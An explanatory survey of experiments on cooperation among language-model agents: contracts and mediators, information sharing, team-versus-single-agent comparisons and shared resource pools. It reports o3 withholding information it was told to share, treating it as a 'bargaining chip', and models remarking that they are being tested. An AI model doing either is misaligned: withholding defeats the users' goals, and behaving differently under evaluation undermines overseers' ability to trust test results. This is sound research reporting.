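A record of agents' past behavior has to show more than who defected. Suppose agent A cheats B, and C then defects against A as punishment. If D sees only that C defected, D may punish C, and agents will become reluctant to punish anyone. D also needs to know that C was playing against A and that A had cheated B. Reputation therefore requires an accurate record that includes this kind of history. It also requires lasting identities, since an agent could otherwise avoid its record by returning under a new name.

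### Mediators and contracts

A mediator can make cooperation an equilibrium in a single round. It is a third party to which agents may hand their choice, and it acts according to who else has done so. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can announce that if both agents delegate to it, it will cooperate on behalf of both, and if only one does, it will defect on that agent's behalf. One agent's payoffs become:

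| Choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than acting alone, and it is better if the partner also delegates. Both agents delegating is therefore an equilibrium in which each gets 2. This equilibrium requires that the mediator not cooperate on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If it did, that agent would get 0 while a defecting partner got 3, so the partner would have no reason to delegate.

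The mediator has to know which agents have delegated to it and be able to act for them, and those agents mustn't be able to take back control. It doesn't need to observe what anyone else does or move any credits.

A contract is an enforced agreement that changes payoffs according to what the parties do. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays its partner 2 credits. An agent that defects alone gets 3 and pays 2, leaving it with 1 and its partner with 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each has 1. An agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. Any payment above 1 credit would make cooperating the better choice.

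This contract moves credits between the agents without withholding any, unlike the all-or-nothing payment for the two-agent project. Like a difference reward, it depends on what each agent did, so somebody has to observe the agents' actions. Somebody also has to be able to collect the payment from an unwilling agent. Enforcing the contract is easy in a game with two buttons, but much harder if it requires an agent to review code carefully.

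Both agents also have to agree. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player makes them on its own. In this example, an agent that promised on its own to pay 2 credits if it defected would have a reason to cooperate, but its partner would still gain by defecting.

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase discussed using payments to deal with harms to others. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) developed the contract method for AI agents in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. Citing a 2024 journal version of that work, Tewolde and colleagues report that some kinds of contract rule out every equilibrium that wastes value, but can divide the gains very unequally. In the prisoner's dilemma,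 for example, an agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could demand a payment of 1 credit when both cooperate, in addition to the penalties for defecting. It would then get 3 credits and its partner 1, which is no more than the partner would get by refusing.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, provided, for repetition and reputation, that further rounds are likely enough. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four. An agent gains nothing by delegating if its partner is certain to defect, and signing a contract has no effect if the partner refuses to sign. We therefore can't predict from the theory whether language models will cooperate.

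### Which mechanisms worked in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues compared the mechanisms in four games:

- Prisoner's dilemma: the same payoffs as above.
- Public goods: three agents each keep 1 credit or contribute it. The experimenters multiply the contributions by 1.5 and divide them equally, so each contributed credit returns 0.5 to its contributor.
- Traveller's dilemma: two agents each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that amount. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Undercutting a partner is tempting until both pick 2.
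- Trust game: one agent decides whether to make a further investment, and the other decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if they both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers ran nearly all possible match-ups three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In repeated games, agents saw the last three rounds, and there was an 80% chance of another round. Reputation took two forms. In the simpler form, an agent saw its partner's past games. The fuller form added the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

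The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the game used the winning proposal. Each agent then chose whether to delegate to the mediator, or whether to sign the contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 means that everyone cooperates:

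| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

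The last column shows estimates of what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Without a mechanism, this selection removes the more cooperative models. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, it removes models that handle the mechanism badly, and cooperation becomes almost complete. The calculation changes only how common each model is, with no learning by the models themselves. The result is therefore more encouraging for a designer who can choose which agents take part than for one who has to accept whatever agents arrive.

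Contracts had the biggest advantage in the public goods game, the only one with more than two agents. This is partly because agents have to delegate their decisions to a mediator, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the best choice but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. Under a signed contract, an agent only has to notice that the cooperative action now has a higher payoff.

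The agents were fairly good at designing these rules. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting for each agent, whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because the two agents have different roles, but a contract sets the same payment for an action in either role. In that game, Claude's proposals worked 83% of the time, compared with between 50% and 67% for the other models. Voting helped filter out poor designs, so one good proposal was often enough.

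A contract can increase the group's total and still leave one agent worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 credits with contracts, less than the 1 credit it would have received if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each agent gets when everyone contributes and no agent pays another. Claude's result varied a great deal between repeats, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A designer who rewards agents with compute would need to check each agent's payoff as well as the group's total, since the most cooperative agent could run out of compute.

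### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Agents cooperated much less under reputation than under repetition, although both can support cooperation in theory. Seeing a partner's record often made them more suspicious, when it should have helped them decide whom to trust. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. They defected between 80% and 100% of the time against agents that had just defected. A few defectors could therefore reduce cooperation across the whole group, particularly since punishing a defector added a defection to the punisher's own record.

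Cooperation fell further when agents received the fuller record, even though it should have solved that problem by showing which defections were punishments. The record contained several layers of nested match histories, which may have been more information than the models could use. Tewolde and colleagues also found that raising the chance of another round, which should encourage cooperation, tended to reduce it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, the average payoff was 1.54 with a 70% chance of another round, 1.41 with 80% and 1.32 with 90%. If the models had been weighing future losses against immediate gains, as the theory assumes, the payoff should have risen or stayed the same.

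Reputation did affect Sol and GLM in Perrault and Wilder's experiment, where both became more generous when they learned that future partners would see their choices. But the prompt gave no history for the other model, so the experiment tested only whether a model would build a good reputation. CoopEval's agents also had to interpret other agents' reputations, and that seems to be much of the difficulty.

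Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation did far better in the stag hunt, where agents have less reason to cheat. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can settle for a smaller catch alone. Cooperating is already an equilibrium, as it is under an all-or-nothing payment, but each agent needs to trust its partner to do its part. The best possible average payoff was 5. Agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with a mediator and 4.33 with a contract.

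This order is almost the reverse of that in the other four games. It suggests that a designer who has already set up a joint condition may gain more from letting agents see each other's record than from adding a contract. Contracts did worst partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only about 3.5 with them. The extra rules perhaps made a simple problem harder to follow. However, these results come from one game with three repeats per match-up.

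### Whether models are repeating textbook answers

Language models' training data includes a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognise the game and give the standard answer without working out which choice has the higher payoff. If so, their behaviour in these games would poorly predict what they will do when a company offers them compute for finishing a project together.

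Tewolde and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out the names of the games and replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with labels such as A0 and A1, but this wasn't enough to disguise the prisoner's dilemma. In a sample response in their appendix, Gemini 3 Flash lists the four payoffs, calls the game a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma" and calculates that defecting is best. The models also did better in this game than in the others, which the researchers suspect may be because it is simple or appears often in training data.

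Recognising the game can't fully explain these results, however. A model that only repeated "defect" would keep defecting after signing a contract, but the models mostly switched to cooperating. They also had to propose payments that changed the incentives, then respond to whichever proposal won the vote. Success with contracts and mediators is therefore better evidence that models respond to stated payoffs than success in repeated games, because a memorised strategy such as copying the partner's last move does well in those games.

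Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their decisions. The most common were maximising their own payoff and looking for an equilibrium, which supports the same reading. But such explanations can be incomplete. When Perrault and Wilder compared models' choices with their reasoning, several changes in Sol's behaviour were barely visible in its reasoning summaries.

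Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their public goods results by changing the game's numbers and presenting it as a story. Llama-3.3-70B mostly kept cooperating and o1-mini mostly kept defecting, so the results don't depend on one particular wording. But the models could still have recognised the game and given a memorised answer.

A better test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. The stag hunt comes close to this, since it resembles the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't reward an agent for defecting against a cooperative partner. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium, in which both agents cooperate. They may have repeated the familiar answer from the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent that doubted its partner would cooperate would also have defected.

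Invented settings avoid famous games, but models can still notice they are being tested. In Perrault and Wilder's simulated environment, GLM 5.3 explicitly mentioned a test, simulation or artificial scenario in 19% of baseline responses, compared with 4% for Fable and almost none for Sol. Even when the prompt told the models they were in an evaluation, GLM mentioned it 46% of the time and Fable 29%, so the absence of such a mention doesn't show that a model thinks the situation is real.

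Manoranjan and Gaikwad's study may be the closest of these to an ordinary deployment, because its agents had a job description and a story as well as a payoff table. They followed their roles far more than the payoffs. The models were much weaker than the ones in CoopEval, and no experiment here gives strong models both a role and a contract. A designer who writes "you are a meticulous reviewer" above a table of credits therefore can't yet be sure which of the two the agent will follow.

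## Dividing information and tools among agents

A designer can also give each agent only part of what a task needs. In the software company's project, one coding agent might hold the password to the test database while the other holds the customer's specification. Neither can finish the work alone, however it responds to the credits in its prompt. The agents therefore need to coordinate, but the restriction doesn't force either of them to share what it has.

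### One-way and mutual dependence

Dependence is one-way if the second agent needs the password but the first needs nothing from the second. Suppose the finished work is worth 10 to the second agent, and the first agent uses tokens worth 1 to pass on the password. The first agent loses by helping, however often the two meet, so the designer has to give it a reward of more than 1 or a share of the result.

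Dependence is mutual if each agent needs what the other holds. If both send, each gets 9. If only one sends, it gets −1 and its partner gets 10. A single exchange is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can again make cooperation worthwhile, since an agent can punish a partner simply by sending nothing more. If the probability of another exchange is $\delta$, sending pays if

$$\frac{9}{1-\delta} \geq 10, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \geq 0.1.$$

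The threshold is lower here than the 1/2 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with credits, because cheating saves very little and loses nearly all the value of the exchange.

If an agent cares only about its own payoff and loses nothing by sending, then in a single exchange it has no reason either to send or to withhold. Even a tiny bonus should then be enough to make it send.

Dividing tools among agents creates a more lasting dependence than dividing information. Once one agent shares information, both have it, and the recipient never has to ask for it again. If only one agent can run the tests, the other has to ask every time it needs them run.

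### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested mutual dependence in the easiest case, where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of company information, such as a department's budget. Each agent started with its own set of pieces and always had two tasks to complete, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory showed which agent held each piece, and agents could send unlimited requests and replies. Each completed task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

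The best policy is for each agent to request every piece it lacks, send every piece that others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A request in one round leads to a submission in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, which the researchers treated as the ceiling. The average was slightly above 200 because the pieces gradually spread and agents had to ask less often.

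They tested eight models, with five runs in each condition. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling. The last five columns show what happened when the researchers changed one part of the set-up:

| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Replies automated | Bonus for sharing | Explicit steps | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 | 81 | 79 |
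| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 | 69 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 | 63 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 67 | 82 | 58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 | 77 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 | 31 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers found almost no correlation between these scores and the models' positions in a public ranking of general ability, but a sample of eight models could easily miss a moderate correlation.

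All of these models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current model would score. They are also somewhat noisy. DeepSeek-R1 reached 76% of the ceiling in a 10-round version, about 46% over 20 rounds and 68% over 30, and nothing about the task explains why 20 rounds should be hardest.

Larger groups made coordination harder for some models. With 20 agents, the maximum rose to 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed 73% of that, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 51%. Twenty copies of DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks in total than ten had.

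### Telling unwillingness from inability

A low score could mean that agents won't share or that they can't work out what to request and submit. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

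When replies were automated, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling, so it clearly understood the task. When requests were automated, it reached only 15%, and the researchers concluded that it was withholding information. The agents' private notes support this. About 39% of o3's notes explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

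Bargaining is a poor strategy here. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, so it has nothing to recover by demanding something in return. If two agents each wait for the other to send first, neither completes its task.

The researchers draw the same conclusion about o3-mini, but the evidence is much weaker. When it made its own requests, o3-mini reached 50% of the ceiling, but it fell to 17% when the system made perfect requests for it. Unwillingness to share can't explain this drop unless the automated requests made o3-mini less willing. Its private notes contained almost no bargaining language. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%.

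The automated requests may have given o3-mini more messages than it could handle. If so, this condition measures how well a model handles many messages as well as whether it wants to help. The same may be true of o3, which submitted only 43% of its ready tasks when requests were automated but all of them when replies were automated. Its notes are therefore important evidence that it was unwilling to help.

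### A sharing bonus, explicit steps and hidden scores

The researchers then tried three ways of getting agents to share more. The first was a bonus of $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece of information an agent sent. With the bonus, o3 rose from 34 completed tasks to 100, about half the ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 132 to 126, but the margin of error on the second figure is about 25 tasks, so the bonus may have had no effect on that model.

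The bonuses can add up to 40% of a task's value. A task needs four pieces, so if all of them come from other agents, the designer pays $4,000 in bonuses for a task worth $10,000.

The second change spelled out the best policy in the prompt as three steps. These instructions did better than the bonus for every model except o3, though some differences are small. The researchers present explicit steps as the remedy for inability and bonuses as the remedy for unwillingness. GPT-5 mini doesn't fit this pattern. It looked unwilling in the automation test, much like o3, yet the instructions raised its output by 99%, while the bonus raised it by 75%. It may have been willing to share once it understood that sharing was part of its job.

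Instructions take almost no effort to add, so a designer should try them first. The bonus is most useful for a model like o3, which reached only 31% of the ceiling when given explicit steps.

The third change hid the other agents' earnings, in case agents were treating the task as a competition. o3-mini rose from 50% of the ceiling to 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 55%, possibly because it had used the others' earnings to follow the group's progress, although the margins of error overlap. The same change also removed public notices and each agent's record of its own earlier notes, so the effects can't be attributed to the hidden earnings alone.

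The environment cancelled repeat transfers, so agents could not earn more bonuses by sending the same piece to the same agent again. They could still earn the bonus by sending pieces that nobody had requested, and some did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's truthful transfers rose from 108% of the requests it received to 126%. If each piece starts with one agent, a group could collect at most 900 bonuses this way, one for sending each of the 100 pieces to each of the nine other agents. Those bonuses would total $900,000, compared with about $2 million for completing 204 tasks.

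Unrequested pieces did no harm in this experiment because messages were free and each piece might be useful later. In a real project, they would use up tokens and distract the recipient. A designer could avoid this by rewarding the sender only when a piece is used in a completed task, but the reward would then depend on the sender's partner finishing the work.

### Linked tasks with newer models

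*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash on longer and more realistic work, using 48 tasks in business operations and software engineering. Each task has three to ten substantial parts, with a median of five. In 47 of the tasks, at least one part has to combine the results of several others. In 38 tasks, the agents also have to stay within limits on a shared resource or keep records consistent as they change.

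The pieces of work in a MAC-Bench task depend on each other, but the benchmark doesn't give different agents different information or tools. Each system decides how to organise the work, so a single agent can attempt a whole task. Chen and colleagues compared a single agent with four multi-agent systems, giving each the same tools, two hours per task and the same cap of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, depending on the task.

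No system completed more than three of the 48 tasks, or 6.25%. The table shows the average share of each task's goals that the systems achieved, with the number of fully completed tasks in brackets:

| System | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7% (2) | 21.9% (3) |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% (3) | 23.9% (2) |
| Superagent | 9.7% (1) | 7.7% (0) |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% (0) | 7.6% (0) |
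| AOrchestra | 5.4% (0) | 6.0% (0) |

Only Meta-Team made more progress than the single agent, and it had first adapted its teams on separate practice tasks. The numbers of tasks the two completed are too close to show which is better, particularly as each system attempted each task only once. Chen and colleagues also ran both models without extended reasoning, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

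Chen and colleagues checked whether work that depended on an earlier result was consistent with it across nine business tasks. With DeepSeek-Flash, Meta-Team met 36% of these dependencies. The results conflicted in 9% of cases, and in the other 56% at least one necessary result didn't exist. Most of the failures therefore came from unfinished work rather than from agents contradicting each other.

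However, contradictions can be hard to spot. In a task about a market, AOrchestra's agents produced a list of allocations and a list of inspections that each looked fine on its own, but 39 of the 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations they were based on. A system that rewards each agent for a correct-looking part would have rewarded both lists, so a joint condition for this kind of work has to compare the parts with each other.

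### What division costs

The main objection to dividing information and tools is that one agent with access to everything might do better. Agents that divide a task have to describe their work to each other, and each message leaves something out. They also use tokens for coordination that a single agent could use for the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes computer scientist Diyi Yang saying that today's best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they share work in pairs.

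A fair comparison between a team and a single agent has to give both the same amount of computing, because extra attempts can improve results even if teamwork contributes nothing. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such comparison, with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. All the agents had the same tools, so the experiment tested the effects of dividing work, not access.

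The effect depended heavily on the task. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a team with a central coordinator scored 63% on financial analysis, compared with 35% for a single agent, a relative gain of 81%. The agents could look into different sources at the same time. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, single agents scored 57%, while teams scored between 17% and 35%. Crafting an item there takes a few steps in a fixed order. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe, which is instantaneous, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

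Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. They checked this rule on two benchmarks, where it correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best team would beat the single agent. They describe it as a practical guide, not a universal law.

The MAC-Bench results suggest that a single agent's poor performance is not enough reason to use a team. The single agent completed only 4% to 6% of tasks, far below the threshold, yet three of the four teams made less progress. However, common benchmarks may give teams little chance to help. Chen and colleagues examined 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs and one of the two benchmarks used to check the rule, and classed 98% as a single job or mainly a series of steps.

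Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, divided work among a planner, an agent that acted and a critic, all using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used an automated search to improve the instructions for the team and for a single agent, with about the same number of model calls for each search. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team then succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks.

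The equal budget covered only the search for better instructions. When the finished systems did the tasks, the team made 32 calls per task and the single agent made 18, so the team gained almost nothing from making 1.8 times as many calls. The planner's advice changed the next action only 14% of the time. But the planner and critic had no information or tools that the acting agent lacked, so the acting agent had little reason to need them. The result is a reason not to create roles for their own sake, at least with a small model.

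Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, come closest to testing forced division, because only one agent in their team could use the tools. The team and a single agent each served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and in the telephone tasks the customer had tools too. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team's limit on tokens written per conversation was four times the 75th percentile for the single agent. No single-agent conversation exceeded this limit, so the team could write at least as much as the single agent had.

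The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the researchers' checks for technical faults, and about the same in the other. Over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44 points). The largest drop was for Gemini 3 Flash on the telephone tasks, from 91% with a single agent to 11% with the team. In the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below the 45% threshold, the team should have done better under the rule, but its success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it then used 5.5 times as many tokens.

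Much of the trouble came from how Yang and Shi divided the tools. The planning agent could neither use the tools nor see descriptions of what they did. Only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. About 13% named a tool that didn't exist, 19% used the wrong names for a tool's inputs, and in 41% of cases the database agent refused the order or did something else and reported back. In a small trial afterwards, Yang and Shi showed the planning agent the descriptions without letting it use the tools, and 13 of 18 orders went through as written. They didn't repeat the main experiment with this change, so it is unknown how much of the 28-point loss it would remove.

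Designers should restrict who can use a tool without hiding how it works. In the software project, the agent that can't open the test database should still know what it contains and how to phrase a request. The public directory provided this kind of information to the ten agents in the information-sharing task, where several models did very well once the replies were reliable.

### When division is still worthwhile

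Dividing a task can make sense when agents can work on its parts at the same time and easily combine the results, as in the financial analysis. But that isn't a reason to withhold information from any of them, because an agent that can see everything can still delegate.

Restricting access is easier to justify when no agent should have access to everything. Two companies may want their agents to work together on a project without showing each other their customer records. Or a company may want to limit the damage if someone tricks one of its agents, for example by denying the agent that reads outside emails access to the payment system. In these cases, divided access should be compared with not doing the project or with accepting the risk, since a single agent with full access isn't acceptable.

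Dividing tools among agents doesn't automatically make a system safer. Yang and Shi had one agent order changes to a database and another carry them out, and found no measurable fall in wrongful changes. They designed the second agent without a veto, although in practice it sometimes refused orders. They also designed a version with a checking agent that could block an order, but didn't test it in this comparison. They cite earlier work on the same airline tasks in which adding a checker raised the rate of succeeding on all four attempts at a task by 6 to 12 percentage points. A designer who divides tools for safety should therefore give the second agent the information and authority to refuse a bad order.

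The benefit also has to be large enough to pay for the lost work. Suppose each completed task is worth 10 and division lowers the success rate by 28 points, as in Yang and Shi's experiment. The designer loses 2.8 per task on average. If division also lowers the chance of a harmful action from 2% to 1%, it is worthwhile only if

$$0.01 \times H > 2.8, \quad \text{so} \quad H > 280,$$

where $H$ is the cost of the harm. The harm has to be at least 28 times as costly as a completed task is valuable. That is plausible for deleting a customer database or sending money to a thief, but not for a badly formatted report. If better descriptions of the tools cut the loss to 5 points, the harm would have to cost only five times as much as a completed task is worth.

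## Sharing a compute budget or another common pool

Agents that draw on a common pool don't need anything from each other. They affect one another only through how much they leave in the pool, so one agent can deplete it for everyone without sending a message.

### How overuse empties a pool

Suppose five agents share a pool of 100 units. Whatever they leave at the end of a round doubles before the next one, up to a maximum of 100. If each agent takes 10, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, and they can go on like this for ever. If each tries to take 12, the pool is empty in the third round:

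| Round | Pool at the start | Taken | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

By then each agent has collected 32 units, more than the 30 it would have had by taking 10 a round. After one more round, agents taking 10 would have 40 each, while the greedy ones would still have 32.

One greedy agent is enough to cause this. If four agents each take 10 per round and one takes 12, the pool starts rounds two to five at 96, 88, 72 and 40, and runs out during round five.

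An agent that cares only about itself still has a reason to overdraw. Taking one extra unit now makes the next round's pool 2 units smaller. If the five agents expect to divide that pool equally, the agent gains 1 now and loses only 2/5 = 0.4 later, while the other four lose 1.6 between them. With $n$ agents, its own loss is $2/n$, so the incentive to overdraw grows with the size of the group. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of losing future rounds can deter agents from overdrawing, but only if they value those rounds enough.

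### What language models do with a renewable pool

GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether groups of language models would preserve a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* reports that most groups failed and looks for the point at which such failures begin.

In its experiment, four copies of one model each managed the electricity of one user. Each user had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so the four together were 11 kWh short in every round. The agents could draw the difference from a shared reserve, use the public grid or cut some of their demand. The prompt included an instruction to each agent to keep its own supply running and a note that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce the group's future capacity, but no request to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

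If the reserve holds $S$ and has room for $K$, it regrows each round by

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right),$$

where $r$ is the growth rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full. The researchers changed only $r$, so that this peak regrowth was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh that the users lacked. The table shows how far the reserve fell short of the half-full level, averaged over 24 rounds and ten runs:

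| Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models sustained the reserve when regrowth could cover their needs and overdrew it when regrowth fell short. With the slowest regrowth, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. More than 93% of the grid electricity in those runs came in the second half, so the agents that overdrew early bore the consequences themselves.

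A small sacrifice would have prevented this. With the slowest regrowth, the four users needed 1.83 kWh more per round than the reserve could replace. Ignoring losses and wear, they could have closed the gap by each giving up just under half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 they each needed at night.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the failure either. In a calculation with four self-interested users, each choosing one fixed policy for the whole run, users that gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before preserved the reserve in every condition, while users with a weight of 90% drained the reserve when regrowth was slow. The models' results resembled those of users with weights of roughly 90% to 92%. Impatience could produce this pattern, but so could poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth. With the slowest regrowth, more reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but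 made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups. They had a model write a strategy in words and then turn it into code, rather than asking it for a decision each round. Half the prompts asked for selfish behaviour and half for behaviour that served the group. In their common-pool game, an agent takes either its full equal share of the pool or half that share. A full pool recovers completely if every agent takes half its share, but the pool never grows back if every agent takes its full share even once.

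The researchers then simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. Users playing in groups of four ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best, and 56% of them still chose the group-minded attitude. In groups of 64, users got only 15% of the way, and 19% still chose that attitude.

Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained agents. Such a group earns enough for other users to copy it. A group of 64 will almost always include some selfish agents, which earn more than the restrained agents around them.

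The damage here comes from users switching to selfish instructions, so a company that writes the instructions for all its agents has an easier problem. When every agent had a group-minded strategy, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well even in groups of 256, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only 50% in groups of 64. Agents in the simulation couldn't communicate or recognise each other individually, so it shows how competition affects a pool that nobody governs. The results depended on how strongly users favoured high earners, although larger groups remained riskier.

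### How compute differs

A compute budget usually renews on a schedule, however much the agents used the day before, so overuse causes delay and crowding rather than permanent loss. For example, a company might allow 50 units of computing a night. If five agents each submit 12 units of work every night, the queue grows by 10 units a night, and after five nights new work waits a full night.

Willis and colleagues describe the same problem for assistants that share a rate-limited connection to a service, where heavy use by some slows everyone down. Crowding can also shut a service down for a time. They cite cases in which AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, accidentally overloaded small code-hosting websites and took them offline.

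The energy results therefore don't apply directly to a nightly allowance. They are more relevant where today's use reduces tomorrow's supply, such as when agents spend a prepaid balance that they must refill from their earnings.

A renewing budget can still be wasted. Suppose each of the five agents has one job that is useless unless it gets all 12 units it needs. Four jobs can finish if the agents run them one after another, but if they divide the 50 units equally, each gets 10 and no job finishes. The agents have to agree on which job will wait, so restraint doesn't solve this problem.

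### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether agents with different users can reach such agreements. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The team's members could usually message each other, though the researchers also tested silent teams. They used 77 scenarios in four environments:

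- Compute budget: between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on one token budget, which is too small for all of them. In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million.
- Merge queue: four programmers each want a faulty change repaired and merged before a release deadline. They share one or two machines that test the changes, and there isn't time for all four.
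- Clinic: urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient.
- Personal assistant: a group of 4 to 16 people orders food or books a trip together, and one of them makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The 74 scenarios outside the merge queue make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of the environments, with Opus first. In the compute and merge environments, 100% is the value of the best possible plan. In the clinic, the score is the share of cases where the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

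| Environment | Coordinator | Team that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator fulfilled the user's specific request about twice as often as the team did. Silent teams rarely fulfilled it and achieved only 7% and 2% on the compute budget.

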